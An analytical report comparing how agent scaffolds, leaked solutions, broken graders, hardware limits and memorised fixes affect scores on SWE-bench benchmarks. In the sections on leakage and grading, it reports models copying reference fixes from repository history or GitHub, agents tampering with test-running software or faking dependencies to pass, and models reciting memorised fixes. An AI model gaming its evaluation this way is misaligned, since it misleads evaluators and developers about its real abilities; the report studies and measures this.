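With SWE-agent, DeepSeek-R1 fixed 2.0% of the Python bugs. It fixed 42.2% of the same bugs with the Agentless pipeline, and 9.4% of the Java bugs with MSWE-agent. DeepSeek-V3 shows the same pattern. These models can clearly repair Python code, so something in the original SWE-agent must have failed with them. Zan and colleagues describe a possible cause. In some Python tasks, the model wrote several valid actions in one turn and the scaffold ran only the last, which submitted the work too early. They don't link this fault to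 the DeepSeek models, so it may not be the cause. But the 40-point gap in Python looks like the result of an incompatibility between these models and SWE-agent, even on the benchmark its developers designed it for. Some of that incompatibility went away when Zan and colleagues repaired the scaffold for other languages.

The ranking of scaffolds also did not carry over from Python to the other languages. The Agentless pipeline had the best Python score with eight of the nine models. In the other languages, MopenHands was best with both Claude models, and MSWE-agent was best with o3-mini and Doubao-1.5-pro. MagentLess was clearly best with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-72B, and narrowly best with o1 and DeepSeek-V3. Zan and colleagues say that MopenHands and MSWE-agent did better in most cases because of their flexible workflows. The pooled scores fit that explanation for the Claude models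 but hardly support it as a general rule.

The scaffolds also rank differently across languages, even with the same model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, MopenHands led in JavaScript, Go, Rust and C++, MSWE-agent led in Java and TypeScript, and they tied in C. In MopenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 5 of the 224 TypeScript tasks, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 25 in MSWE-agent, so a fault in its pairing with MopenHands seems more likely than an inability to write TypeScript. One repository with over 27,000 files supplies 174 of the 224 tasks, so a problem with that repository alone would be enough to explain the low score. MagentLess did have trouble with it, because its description of the repository sometimes exceeded the model's context before the search for the bug could begin.

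### Does the gap grow with difficulty?

Zan and colleagues call a task easy if annotators expected a developer to need at most 15 minutes, medium up to an hour, and hard beyond that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the following numbers of tasks outside Python:

| Difficulty | Tasks | MagentLess | MSWE-agent | MopenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 374 | 44 | 65 | 61 |
| Medium | 650 | 29 | 55 | 71 |
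| Hard | 608 | 5 | 17 | 19 |

MagentLess ranks last at every difficulty level, while the other two scaffolds swap ranks between easy and medium tasks. MopenHands leads MagentLess by 0.38 log-odds on easy tasks, 0.97 on medium ones and 1.36 on hard ones. One would expect this widening gap if scaffolds mattered more on longer tasks.

However, the same model shows no such growth in Python. There, OpenHands led the Agentless pipeline by 0.33 log-odds on easy tasks and 0.38 on medium ones, and each solved five of the 45 hard tasks. The growth outside Python could therefore come from what MagentLess lost when Agentless was adapted to other languages. It also rests on very few hard tasks, and the scaffolds rank differently with o1. With that model, MagentLess led on easy and medium tasks, and the three scaffolds solved 10, 12 and 5 hard ones.

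Some evidence suggests that the method itself is limited, though. Where the human fix changed a single file, MagentLess outscored both other scaffolds in five of the seven languages, so its parsers can't have been failing everywhere. It was weak on fixes that span several files, which are rare in Verified and common in Multi-SWE-bench. It also found the right files more often than MopenHands did, but turned fewer of those finds into working repairs. By contrast, Agentless JS mostly failed to find the right files on SWE-bench Multimodal. A fixed pipeline may well be a poor way to coordinate edits across files. But MagentLess also runs without the stage that picks the best of several patches, and nobody has restored that stage in these languages to see how much of the gap it would close.

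### Models trained for the scaffolds

Scores below 10% leave little room for comparing scaffolds, so newer models on a different set of tasks give a better test. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks from 42 repositories in nine languages, according to *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which ran its own model on the benchmark only in mini-SWE-agent. In *OPEN-SWE-TRACES*, Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) collected 207,489 agent sessions from OpenHands and SWE-agent, trained versions of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on them, and ran each resulting model in two scaffolds, MSWE-agent and MopenHands. The scores are averages of three runs.

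| Open-SWE-Agent version (starting model) | Verified: MSWE-agent / MopenHands (%) | Multilingual: MSWE-agent / MopenHands (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking (Qwen3 Thinking) | 55.3 / 51.8 | 42.3 / 42.4 |
| Thinking (Qwen3 Coder) | 56.3 / 55.8 | 44.1 / 45.0 |
| Instruct (Qwen3 Instruct) | 53.2 / 56.0 | 44.9 / 46.5 |
| Instruct (Qwen3 Coder) | 60.6 / 57.0 | 51.3 / 44.7 |
| Full model, thinking on | 59.3 / 59.1 | 47.6 / 43.3 |
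| Full model, thinking off | 61.7 / 60.2 | 57.1 / 48.4 |

The average gap between the two scaffolds rises from 2.0 points on Verified to 3.7 on Multilingual. Almost all of the increase comes from the last three rows. The best model's gap grows from 1.5 points to 8.7 (0.06 to 0.35 log-odds), and all of these scores are in the middle of the scale. So the gap between scaffolds can persist and even grow on multilingual tasks for a model that solves about half of them.

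But much of this growth may again come from a malfunction. Ahmad and colleagues found that in MopenHands the model got stuck in loops in 5–10% of cases and used up all its turns. If it would otherwise have solved those tasks at its usual MSWE-agent rate of 57%, the loops account for three to six of the 8.7 points. That is probably an overestimate, because agents are more likely to loop on tasks they find hard. At least a few of the points could therefore reflect a better fit or a better method.

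Compatibility also depends on which scaffold a model was trained in. Ahmad and colleagues trained some models on sessions from only one scaffold and then tested them in both. In the unfamiliar scaffold, the models scored 1.0 to 4.2 points lower on Verified and 0.7 to 4.6 points lower on Multilingual. Models trained in MSWE-agent lost less than the others on Multilingual but more on Verified, although Ahmad and colleagues describe it as the better scaffold to train on because its models lose less when they move. The drop also appears in Python, so language-specific tools can't be the only cause.

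These gaps are small next to the effect of training on more languages. With thinking off, a model trained only on Python sessions scored 43.1% on Multilingual, while one trained on all nine languages scored 57.1%. On Verified, the same change added 1.2 points. A model's weak results outside Python can therefore come as much from its training as from its scaffold. All of these models come from one 30-billion-parameter family, whereas Claw-SWE-Bench tests several models with several scaffolds on multilingual tasks.

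Ahmad and colleagues also tested on SWE-bench Pro, but only with MSWE-agent, because MopenHands had persistent integration problems. If they had published MopenHands's score anyway, the gap between the two scaffolds on Pro might have looked very large.

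## Public leaderboards and developers' own scores on SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro left more room for scaffold effects than Verified did, since in early 2026 strong models solved only about half of its 731 public tasks. Three organisations have published scores for one of those models, Claude Opus 4.5, ranging from 45.9% to 52.0%, and a figure of 55.4% has also circulated. This range of six to ten points may not be due to the scaffold alone, because the runs also differed in other ways.

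### Scores for Claude Opus 4.5

Scale AI maintains the benchmark's standard leaderboard and tested Opus 4.5 in SWE-agent. Anthropic reported its own results in the model's system card, a document on capabilities and safety. The other scores come from Augment Code, which sells a coding agent called Auggie. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) compares Auggie with two other commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Cursor.

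| Publisher | Scaffold | Score | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | SWE-agent | 45.89% (±3.60) | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Not named | 51.6% with extended thinking, 52.0% without | Average of five |
| Joobandi | Auggie | 51.80% | Not stated |
| Joobandi | Cursor | 50.21% | Not stated |
| Joobandi | Claude Code | 49.75% | Not stated |

Anthropic describes SWE-bench Pro as a set of 1,865 problems, but outsiders can't download most of those, so Anthropic presumably used the 731 public ones. Joobandi doesn't state the reasoning effort or budget, and the post's numbers are slightly inconsistent, which matters because Auggie's lead is also small. The post says Auggie solved 15 more tasks than Cursor and 17 more than Claude Code, but the percentages imply about 12 and 15. Two of the three percentages also don't match any whole number of tasks out of 731, which could be explained by averaging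 several runs or leaving out some tasks.

The 55.4% figure is for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, and it does not seem to come from an actual run. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* took it from a March 2026 page by Morph, which sells a code-search tool and access to coding models. A chart by Quesma (2026) also includes it, as a self-reported score, but Anthropic's system card gives 51.6% and 52.0%. By November, Morph's page listed 55.4% as the score of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max and no longer gave that score for Claude Code.

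Morph also published a very different number for the same pairing in *Augment Code vs Claude Code in 2026* (2026), which puts Claude Code with Opus 4.5 at about 34.8%. That is exactly 17 points below Auggie's 51.8%, so Morph probably misread Joobandi's 17 tasks as 17 percentage points. Neither figure for this pairing is usable.

The 55.4% score would add little evidence that scaffolds matter, even if it were kept. It is 5.7 points above Joobandi's score for the same model in Claude Code, and the gap between Auggie and SWE-agent is only 5.9 points. If both Claude Code scores were right, scores would vary about as much with who published them as with the scaffold used.

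### The case for a scaffold effect

The position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* compares the effect of changing the model with the effect of changing the scaffold. Six leading models on Scale AI's board, all run in SWE-agent, score between 41.0% and 45.9%, a spread of 4.9 points. Opus 4.5 gains 9.5 points when it runs in Claude Code instead of SWE-agent. On these figures, the choice of scaffold affects scores about twice as much as the choice among leading models. The paper limits this claim to long tasks and models of similar ability. It also acknowledges that public scores are only observational evidence, because different teams with different budgets built the scaffolds.

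Without the 55.4% score, the range for Opus 4.5 shrinks from 9.5 points to 5.9, which is still more than 4.9. The model's other traceable scores are all 3.9 to 6.1 points higher than Scale AI's. They come from two organisations, and Anthropic averaged five runs, so one lucky run can't explain them.

Joobandi also offers a plausible explanation for Auggie's extra solutions. One task requires a fix to password hashing in Ansible, a tool for automating servers, where the relevant code includes high-level filters and a low-level utility. A text search easily finds the filters, and most agents stopped there, but the hidden test calls the utility directly. Auggie found the utility with an index of the whole codebase that matches by meaning as well as by keyword. Fixes on SWE-bench Pro change four files on average, so a tool like this could well help more than it did on Verified. However, Joobandi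 describes only this task and doesn't report how many of the extra solutions came from the index.

The gap is larger for GPT-5.2 Codex. Morph lists it at 56.4% in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, while Scale AI's board lists it at 41.0% in SWE-agent, a difference of 15.4 points. But Joobandi also ran the model in Codex and got only 46.5%. So 9.9 of the 15.4 points separate two publishers' scores in what appears to be the same scaffold, and only 5.5 separate Joobandi's Codex run from Scale AI's SWE-agent run. The two Codex runs may have used different Codex versions or levels of reasoning effort, either of which could raise a score a great deal.

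### What else differs between the runs

When SWE-bench Pro launched in September 2025, Scale AI reported a score of 23.3% for GPT-5 in SWE-agent. Its current leaderboard lists GPT-5 at 41.8%, labelled as high reasoning effort and apparently still in SWE-agent. This 18.5-point rise is larger than any gap between scaffolds described above. Scale AI notes that some rows had a cost cap and a limit of 50 turns, while the rest had no cost cap and a limit of 250 turns. Looser limits, more reasoning or a newer version of SWE-agent could each have contributed to the rise.

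A turn limit is arguably part of the scaffold, since the scaffold decides when a run stops, but anyone can change it in a configuration file. If Auggie's extra points over SWE-agent came from a higher turn limit, a developer who switches to Auggie for its code search will be disappointed. Future AGI's *Coding Agent Harness Benchmarks* points out that Scale AI's board is itself not a fully controlled comparison, because the limits differ between rows.

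Extended thinking is a less likely explanation for the Opus 4.5 gap. In Anthropic's runs, turning it off changed the score by only 0.4 points.

Repairs to the test environment can also affect scores. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, about a coding model in development, describes the faults its team had to fix before it trusted its SWE-bench Pro scores. Dependencies were missing or wrong, scaffolds handled timeouts differently, some patches failed to apply, and the grader sometimes ran out of memory. A team that fixes such faults will get higher scores than one that doesn't, even with identical agents. Environments also differ in whether the agent can find the human-written fix online or in the repository's history.

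Reporting only the best result also inflates scores a little. Cognition ran Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in three scaffolds and reported the best result. If three equally good scaffolds each have a random error of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 1.3 points too high on average.

Weak evidence suggests that even the whole gap for Opus 4.5 can appear within SWE-agent. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro 1.0 (test)*, an aggregator page, lists the model at 51.6%, apparently using that scaffold, though this may be Anthropic's score with a guessed scaffold label.

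Comparisons by a single team avoid some of these problems and show much smaller gaps. Joobandi's three scores for Opus 4.5 differ by at most 2.1 points, or 0.08 log-odds, which chance alone could easily produce. Even a lead of 15 tasks is weak evidence, because if two equally good scaffolds had different outcomes on about 100 tasks, one of them would lead by at least that much about 16% of the time.

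Morph reports a gain of similar size from adding WarpGrep, its own search tool, to existing agents. The tool searches in a separate context window and returns only the relevant lines, so the files it rejects never reach the main model. Morph found an improvement of 2.1 to 2.2 points with every model it tested. That range is surprisingly narrow, since reruns of a single agent often differ by more than a point. With Opus 4.6, Morph also measured a 15.6% lower cost and a 28% shorter running time, which might matter more to a buyer than the higher score.

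Both companies were testing products they sell, so these gains are more likely to be too high than too low. The comparisons also don't establish how much lower SWE-agent scores. Joobandi copied Scale AI's score for SWE-agent rather than rerunning it. Auggie, Cursor and Claude Code are all mature commercial products, and they could score close to each other but well above SWE-agent.

The other half of the position paper's comparison, the 4.9-point range across six models, is weak too. If each score had a random error of 1.5 points, six equally good models would span about 3.8 points on average, so the scores barely distinguish these models. The paper deliberately uses the six highest rows to compare models of similar ability, but this guarantees a narrow range and makes it depend on which models were on the leaderboard in March.

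### Scale AI's board in late 2026

By October 2026 that range was much wider. Scale AI's board had 25 models, and the top five had run in mini-SWE-agent instead of SWE-agent. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led with 61.5%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 59.1%, the earlier Muse Spark with 55.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 with 51.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 46.1%. These five models span 15.4 points in one scaffold, more than the 9.5 points between scaffolds in the position paper. The paper's two-to-one ratio of scaffold differences to model differences would therefore have reversed within months, even with the untraceable Claude Code score included.

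The change of scaffold also makes it hard to tell how much the models on the board have improved. Every mini-SWE-agent row ranks above every SWE-agent row, and no model is listed with both. Opus 4.6 is six points ahead of Opus 4.5, but it ran in the newer scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, with thinking turned on. Since Opus 4.5 scored four to six points higher outside Scale AI's set-up, the new model might account for all of the improvement or almost none of it. CAIS avoids this problem by running every model in Terminus-2, a scaffold with only a command line.

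Morph says that Scale AI runs every model "through identical scaffolding", but later on the same page it mentions the two scaffolds (and counts three mini-SWE-agent rows where Scale AI marks five). It also says that developers' scores usually differ from Scale AI's by 10 to 30 points. One of its examples compares Anthropic's score for Claude Opus 4.8 with Scale AI's score for a different model, Opus 4.6. The gaps are smaller when both scores are for the same model. In the table, the developers' scores for Opus 4.5 come from Anthropic, those for Opus 4.6 from Quesma's chart, and the rest from Morph.

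| Model | Scaffold on Scale AI's board | Scale AI | Developer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | SWE-agent | 41.0% | 56.4% | 15.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-agent | 45.9% | 52.0% | 6.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | mini-SWE-agent | 46.1% | 54.2% | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | mini-SWE-agent | 51.9% | 53.4% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | mini-SWE-agent | 59.1% | 57.7% | −1.4 |

The average difference between the leaderboard and developers' own scores is about 11 points for the two SWE-agent rows and under three for the three mini-SWE-agent rows. GPT-5.4 scored higher in the minimal scaffold than in OpenAI's own report. With so few models this is only suggestive, but it would fit the explanation that SWE-agent or its limits held strong models back and that a plain command line was nearly enough. Most of the 15-point gap for GPT-5.2 Codex would then not be evidence that elaborate scaffolds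 help. Alternatively, leaked solutions may have raised some of the mini-SWE-agent scores.

Scale AI's separate board for the 276 private tasks also mixes results from old and new set-ups. GPT-5's score there is still 14.9%, as it was at launch, while its public score has risen from 23.3% to 41.8%. The apparent drop from public to private code has therefore grown from 8 points to 27 without any new private result. Much of that drop probably comes from the older set-up used for the private score, yet Morph advises buyers to trust the private scores most.

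Scale AI's board doesn't list any of the newest models. Morph lists developer-reported scores of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, 80.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 64.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without scores for these models in a shared scaffold, it is unknown how much the scaffold affected their results. The top score is also already near 90%, so the room for scaffold effects is shrinking again. On 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Scale AI made the 642-task SWE-Bench Pro V2 the default download, so newer scores may not come from the same 731 tasks as older ones.

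## Audits of leaked solutions and faulty grading

Some score differences on SWE-bench Pro may come from agents finding the human-written fix during the test and copying it. A scaffold that lets the model search the web may score higher than one that doesn't for that reason alone.

Leaked fixes can also make a real difference between scaffolds look smaller. Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks unaided in one scaffold and 50% in another, and in both it finds leaked fixes for half of the tasks it would otherwise fail. It then scores 80% and 75%, so the gap shrinks from ten points to five.

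*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) distinguishes this leakage, in which the solution reaches the model during the test, from contamination, in which the solution was in the model's training data. An evaluator can stop leakage by sealing the test environment, but this does not prevent contamination.

### How much copying adds

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured leakage directly on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual by removing the answers and running the same agents again. The software that built the test environments had deleted later history only from the Python repositories, so the others still contained the fixes. Some task descriptions also gave the number of the pull request (a proposed code change) that contained the fix.

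Zheng and colleagues ran eight models in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent scaffold, before and after deleting the repository's later history. No model scored higher after the deletion. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Each score comes from a single run, so the smaller losses could be chance, but it would be rare for none of the eight models to gain by chance. The standard set-up blocks the network, so these losses seem to come from repository history alone.

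Agents that can use the web as well may gain more. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, reran several models with the history removed and the network mostly closed. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports these losses:

| Model | Loss on SWE-bench Pro | Loss on SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 20.7 points (74.7% to 54.0%) | 7.5 points |
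| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 14.1 points (87.1% to 73.0%) | 9.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 1 point | Under 1 point |

Cursor also had a language model review all 731 of Opus 4.8's sessions on SWE-bench Pro. It classified 63% of the successes, or about 55% of all tasks, as cases where Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix. Yet sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14 points, so Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks without copying. The number of copied solutions therefore greatly overstates how much copying raises the score. Even the 14-point drop may slightly overstate the effect, because closing the network also blocks documentation that a developer could fairly read.

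The team that repaired SWE-bench Pro found a similar problem. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that a leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub, which hosts the projects, on 351 tasks it solved. When the team blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks again. The other 114 account for 15.6 percentage points on the 731 public tasks, although some might have failed on any rerun.

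*SWE-Bench Pro V2* also cites a separate repair from September 2026, called SWE-Bench Pro Verified. Blocking leaks in that version turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. Chance alone should produce similar numbers of changes in each direction, so most of the 186 must come from losing access to the leaked solutions. If the runs covered all 731 tasks, the model's score fell by 23 percentage points.

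Copying varies between models and between audits. Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, reviewed about 90 SWE-bench Pro attempts per model. VentureBeat reports that copied fixes made up about 25% of the passes by Claude Opus 4.6 and 18% of those by Opus 4.7, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never copied from the repository history. Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts in early runs with web access, and discarded those runs. Jain concludes that copying is more common with newer models, but on SWE-bench Pro the newer Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of its sessions.

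Prompts may explain some of this variation. Jain found that models tried to look up the answer more often when told to keep working without stopping. Because the prompt is part of the scaffold, models can look up answers more often under one scaffold than another, even when both give them the same access.

### Access in different scaffolds

CAIS points out that agents in command-line scaffolds such as mini-SWE-agent and Terminus-2 can search the repository's history or download the corrected code unless someone prevents it. The original SWE-agent set-up for SWE-bench Pro also left the full history in place. Access to the history alone is therefore unlikely to explain why every mini-SWE-agent row on Scale AI's leaderboard ranks above every SWE-agent row, although the newer models run in mini-SWE-agent may have used that access more.

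Native scaffolds give agents another route to leaked solutions, because some of their web tools run outside the test container. Closing the container's network doesn't disable those tools, so the V2 team switched them off separately in Claude Code and Codex. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests agents on work such as refactoring and writing tests, found lookups of online source code only in Codex. They occurred in 4 of 210 attempts, and all 4 of those attempts failed.

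Countermeasures can also treat scaffolds unequally. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes an evaluation that forbids agents to inspect the repository's history. The evaluators disable this ability in scaffolds that have a setting for it. In other scaffolds, they check the session afterwards and count any success that used the forbidden commands as a failure. An agent can therefore fail a task that it might have solved if its scaffold had blocked those commands. Developers also read history for ordinary reasons, such as finding out why a piece of code exists, so the check may sometimes penalise innocent behaviour.

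None of the before-and-after tests described here ran one model in several scaffolds, so they can't show how much of the published score differences between scaffolds comes from leakage. For Claude Opus 4.5, leaked fixes probably don't explain the gap between Anthropic's score and Scale AI's SWE-agent score. CAIS hid the history, blocked GitHub's main addresses and still reported 51.4% for that model in Terminus-2, which nearly matches Anthropic's result and is 5.5 points above Scale AI's. This reasoning assumes that the model didn't find a way past the block.

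### Broken tasks

Tests can also give the wrong verdict on an agent's code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, and OpenAI withdrew its February recommendation of the benchmark. An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, which confirmed 200 as broken. Human engineers, five per task, counted 249 as broken.

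Most of the faults make correct solutions fail. Some tests require details that the instructions don't mention, and some instructions leave out a requirement or point to the wrong behaviour. Other tests are so weak that incomplete solutions pass, a fault that affects 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions.

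Datacurve's audit also found frequent grading errors on SWE-bench Pro. A language model judged attempts at 30 random tasks each from SWE-bench Pro and Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE. On SWE-bench Pro, VentureBeat reports, the graders rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. On DeepSWE, the rates were 1.1% and 0.3%. In one case, an agent solved the task but failed because the tests tried to import a helper function that existed only in the human developer's version. The sample is small and Datacurve has an interest in a result that favours its own benchmark, but OpenAI's audit makes the high error rate on SWE-bench Pro easier to believe.

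Grading errors that affect all scaffolds equally reduce the measured score differences between them. If a grader rejects 20% of correct solutions and accepts 10% of wrong ones, two scaffolds that correctly solve 60% and 50% of tasks score 52% and 45%, which reduces a ten-point difference to seven.

Strict tests also increase the advantage of having a leaked solution. A copied fix has the exact names and structure the tests require, so it can pass where an equally good solution fails. A scaffold with access to the fix could therefore gain most on tasks that an agent without access has little chance of passing.

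The V2 revision repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, for a total of 480 (66%). For 223 of the repaired tasks, the team changed only grading files, for example to run the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. Another 15 repairs changed the wording of the instructions without fixing any defect. The total therefore doesn't mean that twice as many tasks were broken as OpenAI thought. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. They kept a revised instruction only if a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, could pass the hidden tests using the new text.

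### Graders that penalise one scaffold

Some faults affect one scaffold more than another. To compare scaffolds, the V2 team ran three open models in mini-SWE-agent and in Pi and OpenCode, which have more tools. Pi and OpenCode came with their own version of Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, while the grader used a different version. In 13 trials, an agent rebuilt part of the project for its scaffold's version of Node, and the grader crashed when it loaded the result. All 13 trials counted as failures, and none were in mini-SWE-agent.

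Only 13 of the 5,778 trials crashed, but that matters when scores are this close. With Kimi K3, OpenCode led Pi by 1.7 points, or 11 tasks. Five of Kimi K3's trials crashed in Pi and two in OpenCode. If all seven would otherwise have passed, OpenCode's lead would have been eight tasks, and Pi's deficit against mini-SWE-agent would have fallen from ten tasks to five.

The original environments would have lowered the scores of Pi and OpenCode much more. Neither would install on some of the older task images until the V2 team added the missing system packages. Without those repairs, someone running the comparison could have recorded every such task as a failure of the scaffold.

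Other faults penalise habits that a scaffold may encourage. In 44 runs with Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, the agent edited a test data file, which prevented the old grader from applying the hidden tests. In at least one of these tasks, every correct solution has to update that file, so the grader penalised a necessary edit. A scaffold that encourages the model to keep test data up to date would presumably lose more tasks this way.

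SWE-bench Pro's standard prompt told agents not to modify the tests, which may also have reduced the measured advantage of scaffolds that make the model test its own work. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran new tests in over 80% of their DeepSWE attempts, but in only 28% and 18% of their SWE-bench Pro attempts. The V2 team removed the instruction and made the grader undo changes to test files instead.

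V2's "locked protocol" addresses both leakage and grading. While the agent works, its container can connect only to the model, and its repository history doesn't contain the fix. The evaluators then apply the agent's patch in a fresh container and run the tests there. Previously, the grader ran in the agent's own container, where an agent could pass by tampering with the software that runs the tests. Some agents that couldn't download a dependency made a fake one outside their patch, so their solutions passed in the used container but failed in the fresh one.

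However, when the V2 team compared scaffolds, it graded the runs in the agent's own container instead of a fresh one, which is how the rebuilt Node files reached the grader. A fresh container would probably have prevented the 13 crashes, as long as the patch didn't include the rebuilt files.

### Hardware and time limits

Agents install software and run tests, so the computer they use affects their scores too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes runs of one Claude model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest setting shut down any container that exceeded the task's recommended resources, even briefly. Removing all limits raised the success rate by six points.

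Fewer crashes explain only part of the improvement. As resources rose to three times the recommended level, the crash rate fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. With further increases, the success rate rose by almost four percentage points while the crash rate fell by only 1.6. The agents had begun to solve tasks in ways that need a lot of memory, such as installing large libraries or running heavy test suites.

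Extra memory had a smaller effect on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leaderboard differences below three points unless the set-ups are known to match.

Since Anthropic used the same scaffold throughout, its results don't show whether tight limits hurt some scaffolds more than others. They probably sometimes do, since a scaffold that runs several processes at once needs more memory than one that runs a single command at a time.

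Time limits also differ. CAIS allows 100 minutes per task on SWE-bench Pro, while V2 allows 50, which leaves less room for a scaffold that takes many slow steps. But Gemini 3.8 Flash still passed 65 of the 78 V2 tasks on which it ran out of time, with the code it had written so far. Mini-SWE-agent also stops any command after 30 seconds by default, so an agent has to run a long test suite in the background, which Pi and OpenCode don't require.

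Benchmark developers can reduce this noise. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to reset each task's time, processor and memory limits, and they report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

### Memorised fixes

Even in a sealed environment, a model can use what it remembers from training. In February 2026, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about SWE-bench Verified, with up to 15 turns per task to vary its prompts. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of some fixes. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identifier to recite the issue text and the exact code change. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the issue did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later release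 of Django.

Memorised fixes could narrow the spread in scores and hide differences between scaffolds, just as a leak shared by every scaffold would. A model that already knows which file to change, and how, needs little help from search tools or context management, so it may do well even in a poor scaffold.

But memorization could also widen the score differences between scaffolds if some scaffolds help the model recall fixes better than others. Scaffolds put different text around the issue and show the model different amounts of code, and either could affect what it recalls. A scaffold also has to let the model turn a remembered fix into a valid patch, and the ports to other languages showed that not every scaffold does this reliably.

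To find out which effect is larger, someone would have to measure contamination in several scaffolds. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) marks a task as contaminated if the model can complete distinctive snippets from the task's repository, which suggests that the repository was in its training data, and if the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. On three open models with known training data, this method separated contaminated from clean tasks with an AUC of about 0.9.

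Wu and colleagues then removed the marked tasks from leaderboard results for SWE-bench Verified and Multi-SWE-bench. On medium-difficulty tasks, the resolve rates of the top ten submissions fell by more than a fifth. The loss shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which suggests that newer models depend less on memorised fixes. These figures don't show whether memory helps some scaffolds more than others, because leaderboard submissions differ in model as well as scaffold. If memory raised every scaffold's score by the same proportion, it would widen the gaps between them in percentage points. For example, if two scaffolds that score 50% and 40% each lost a fifth of their score when the contaminated tasks were removed, they would fall to 40% and 32%, and the gap would narrow from ten points to eight.

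Even the overall drop is only indirect evidence of memorisation. The method can only suggest that a model could have seen a fix, not that it recalled the fix during the test. The marked tasks may also be easier for other reasons. A direct test would run several scaffolds on matched sets of tasks from before and after the model's training cutoff, but neither Wu and colleagues nor OpenAI did this.

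Comparing an agent's patch with the human one doesn't settle whether the model memorised the fix either. *SWE Atlas* finds little textual overlap between successful solutions and the reference ones, but acknowledges that this doesn't rule out memorisation. Wu and colleagues point out that a model can remember the logic of a fix and write it differently, especially after a long session.

SWE-bench Pro appears to be less contaminated than Verified. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination in Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But that check dates from February 2026, and later models may have seen more of the public code. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic screened SWE-bench Pro for signs of memorisation when it released Opus 4.7 and left the suspicious tasks out of its headline score.

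V2's locked protocol stops agents from retrieving a fix, so it is fair to call the benchmark resistant to leakage. Models may still have memorised fixes, which *SWE-Bench Pro V2* lists as a limitation, because the public repositories and their fixes are older than the models tested. Opus 5's score of 99.4% could therefore include some remembered solutions. V2's resistance to contamination still depends on the original choice of code under copyleft licences.

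DeepSWE's tasks are newly written, which gives better protection against leaked solutions, but mainly for models trained before its release. Datacurve has published the full dataset and the agents' sessions, so later models could learn the answers from them.

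## Reruns of one model in its developer's scaffold and in a minimal one

Public leaderboard scores for one model often come from organisations that used different turn limits, software environments and protections against leaked fixes. A team that runs the model in two scaffolds itself can keep these conditions the same. Several teams have done so on hard benchmarks, usually comparing the model's native scaffold with a minimal one. Their results range from a lead of about 25 points for the native scaffold to a lead of 10 points for the minimal one.

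### GPT models in Codex and Terminus-2

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) normally uses the command-line scaffold Terminus-2. To check its set-up, it also ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two smaller versions, mini and nano, in Codex. It closed the known leaks first, then ran the models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro at the "xhigh" reasoning setting.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Gap in points (log-odds) | OpenAI's own score |
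|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 (0.17) | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 (0.50) | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 (0.60) | 52.4% |

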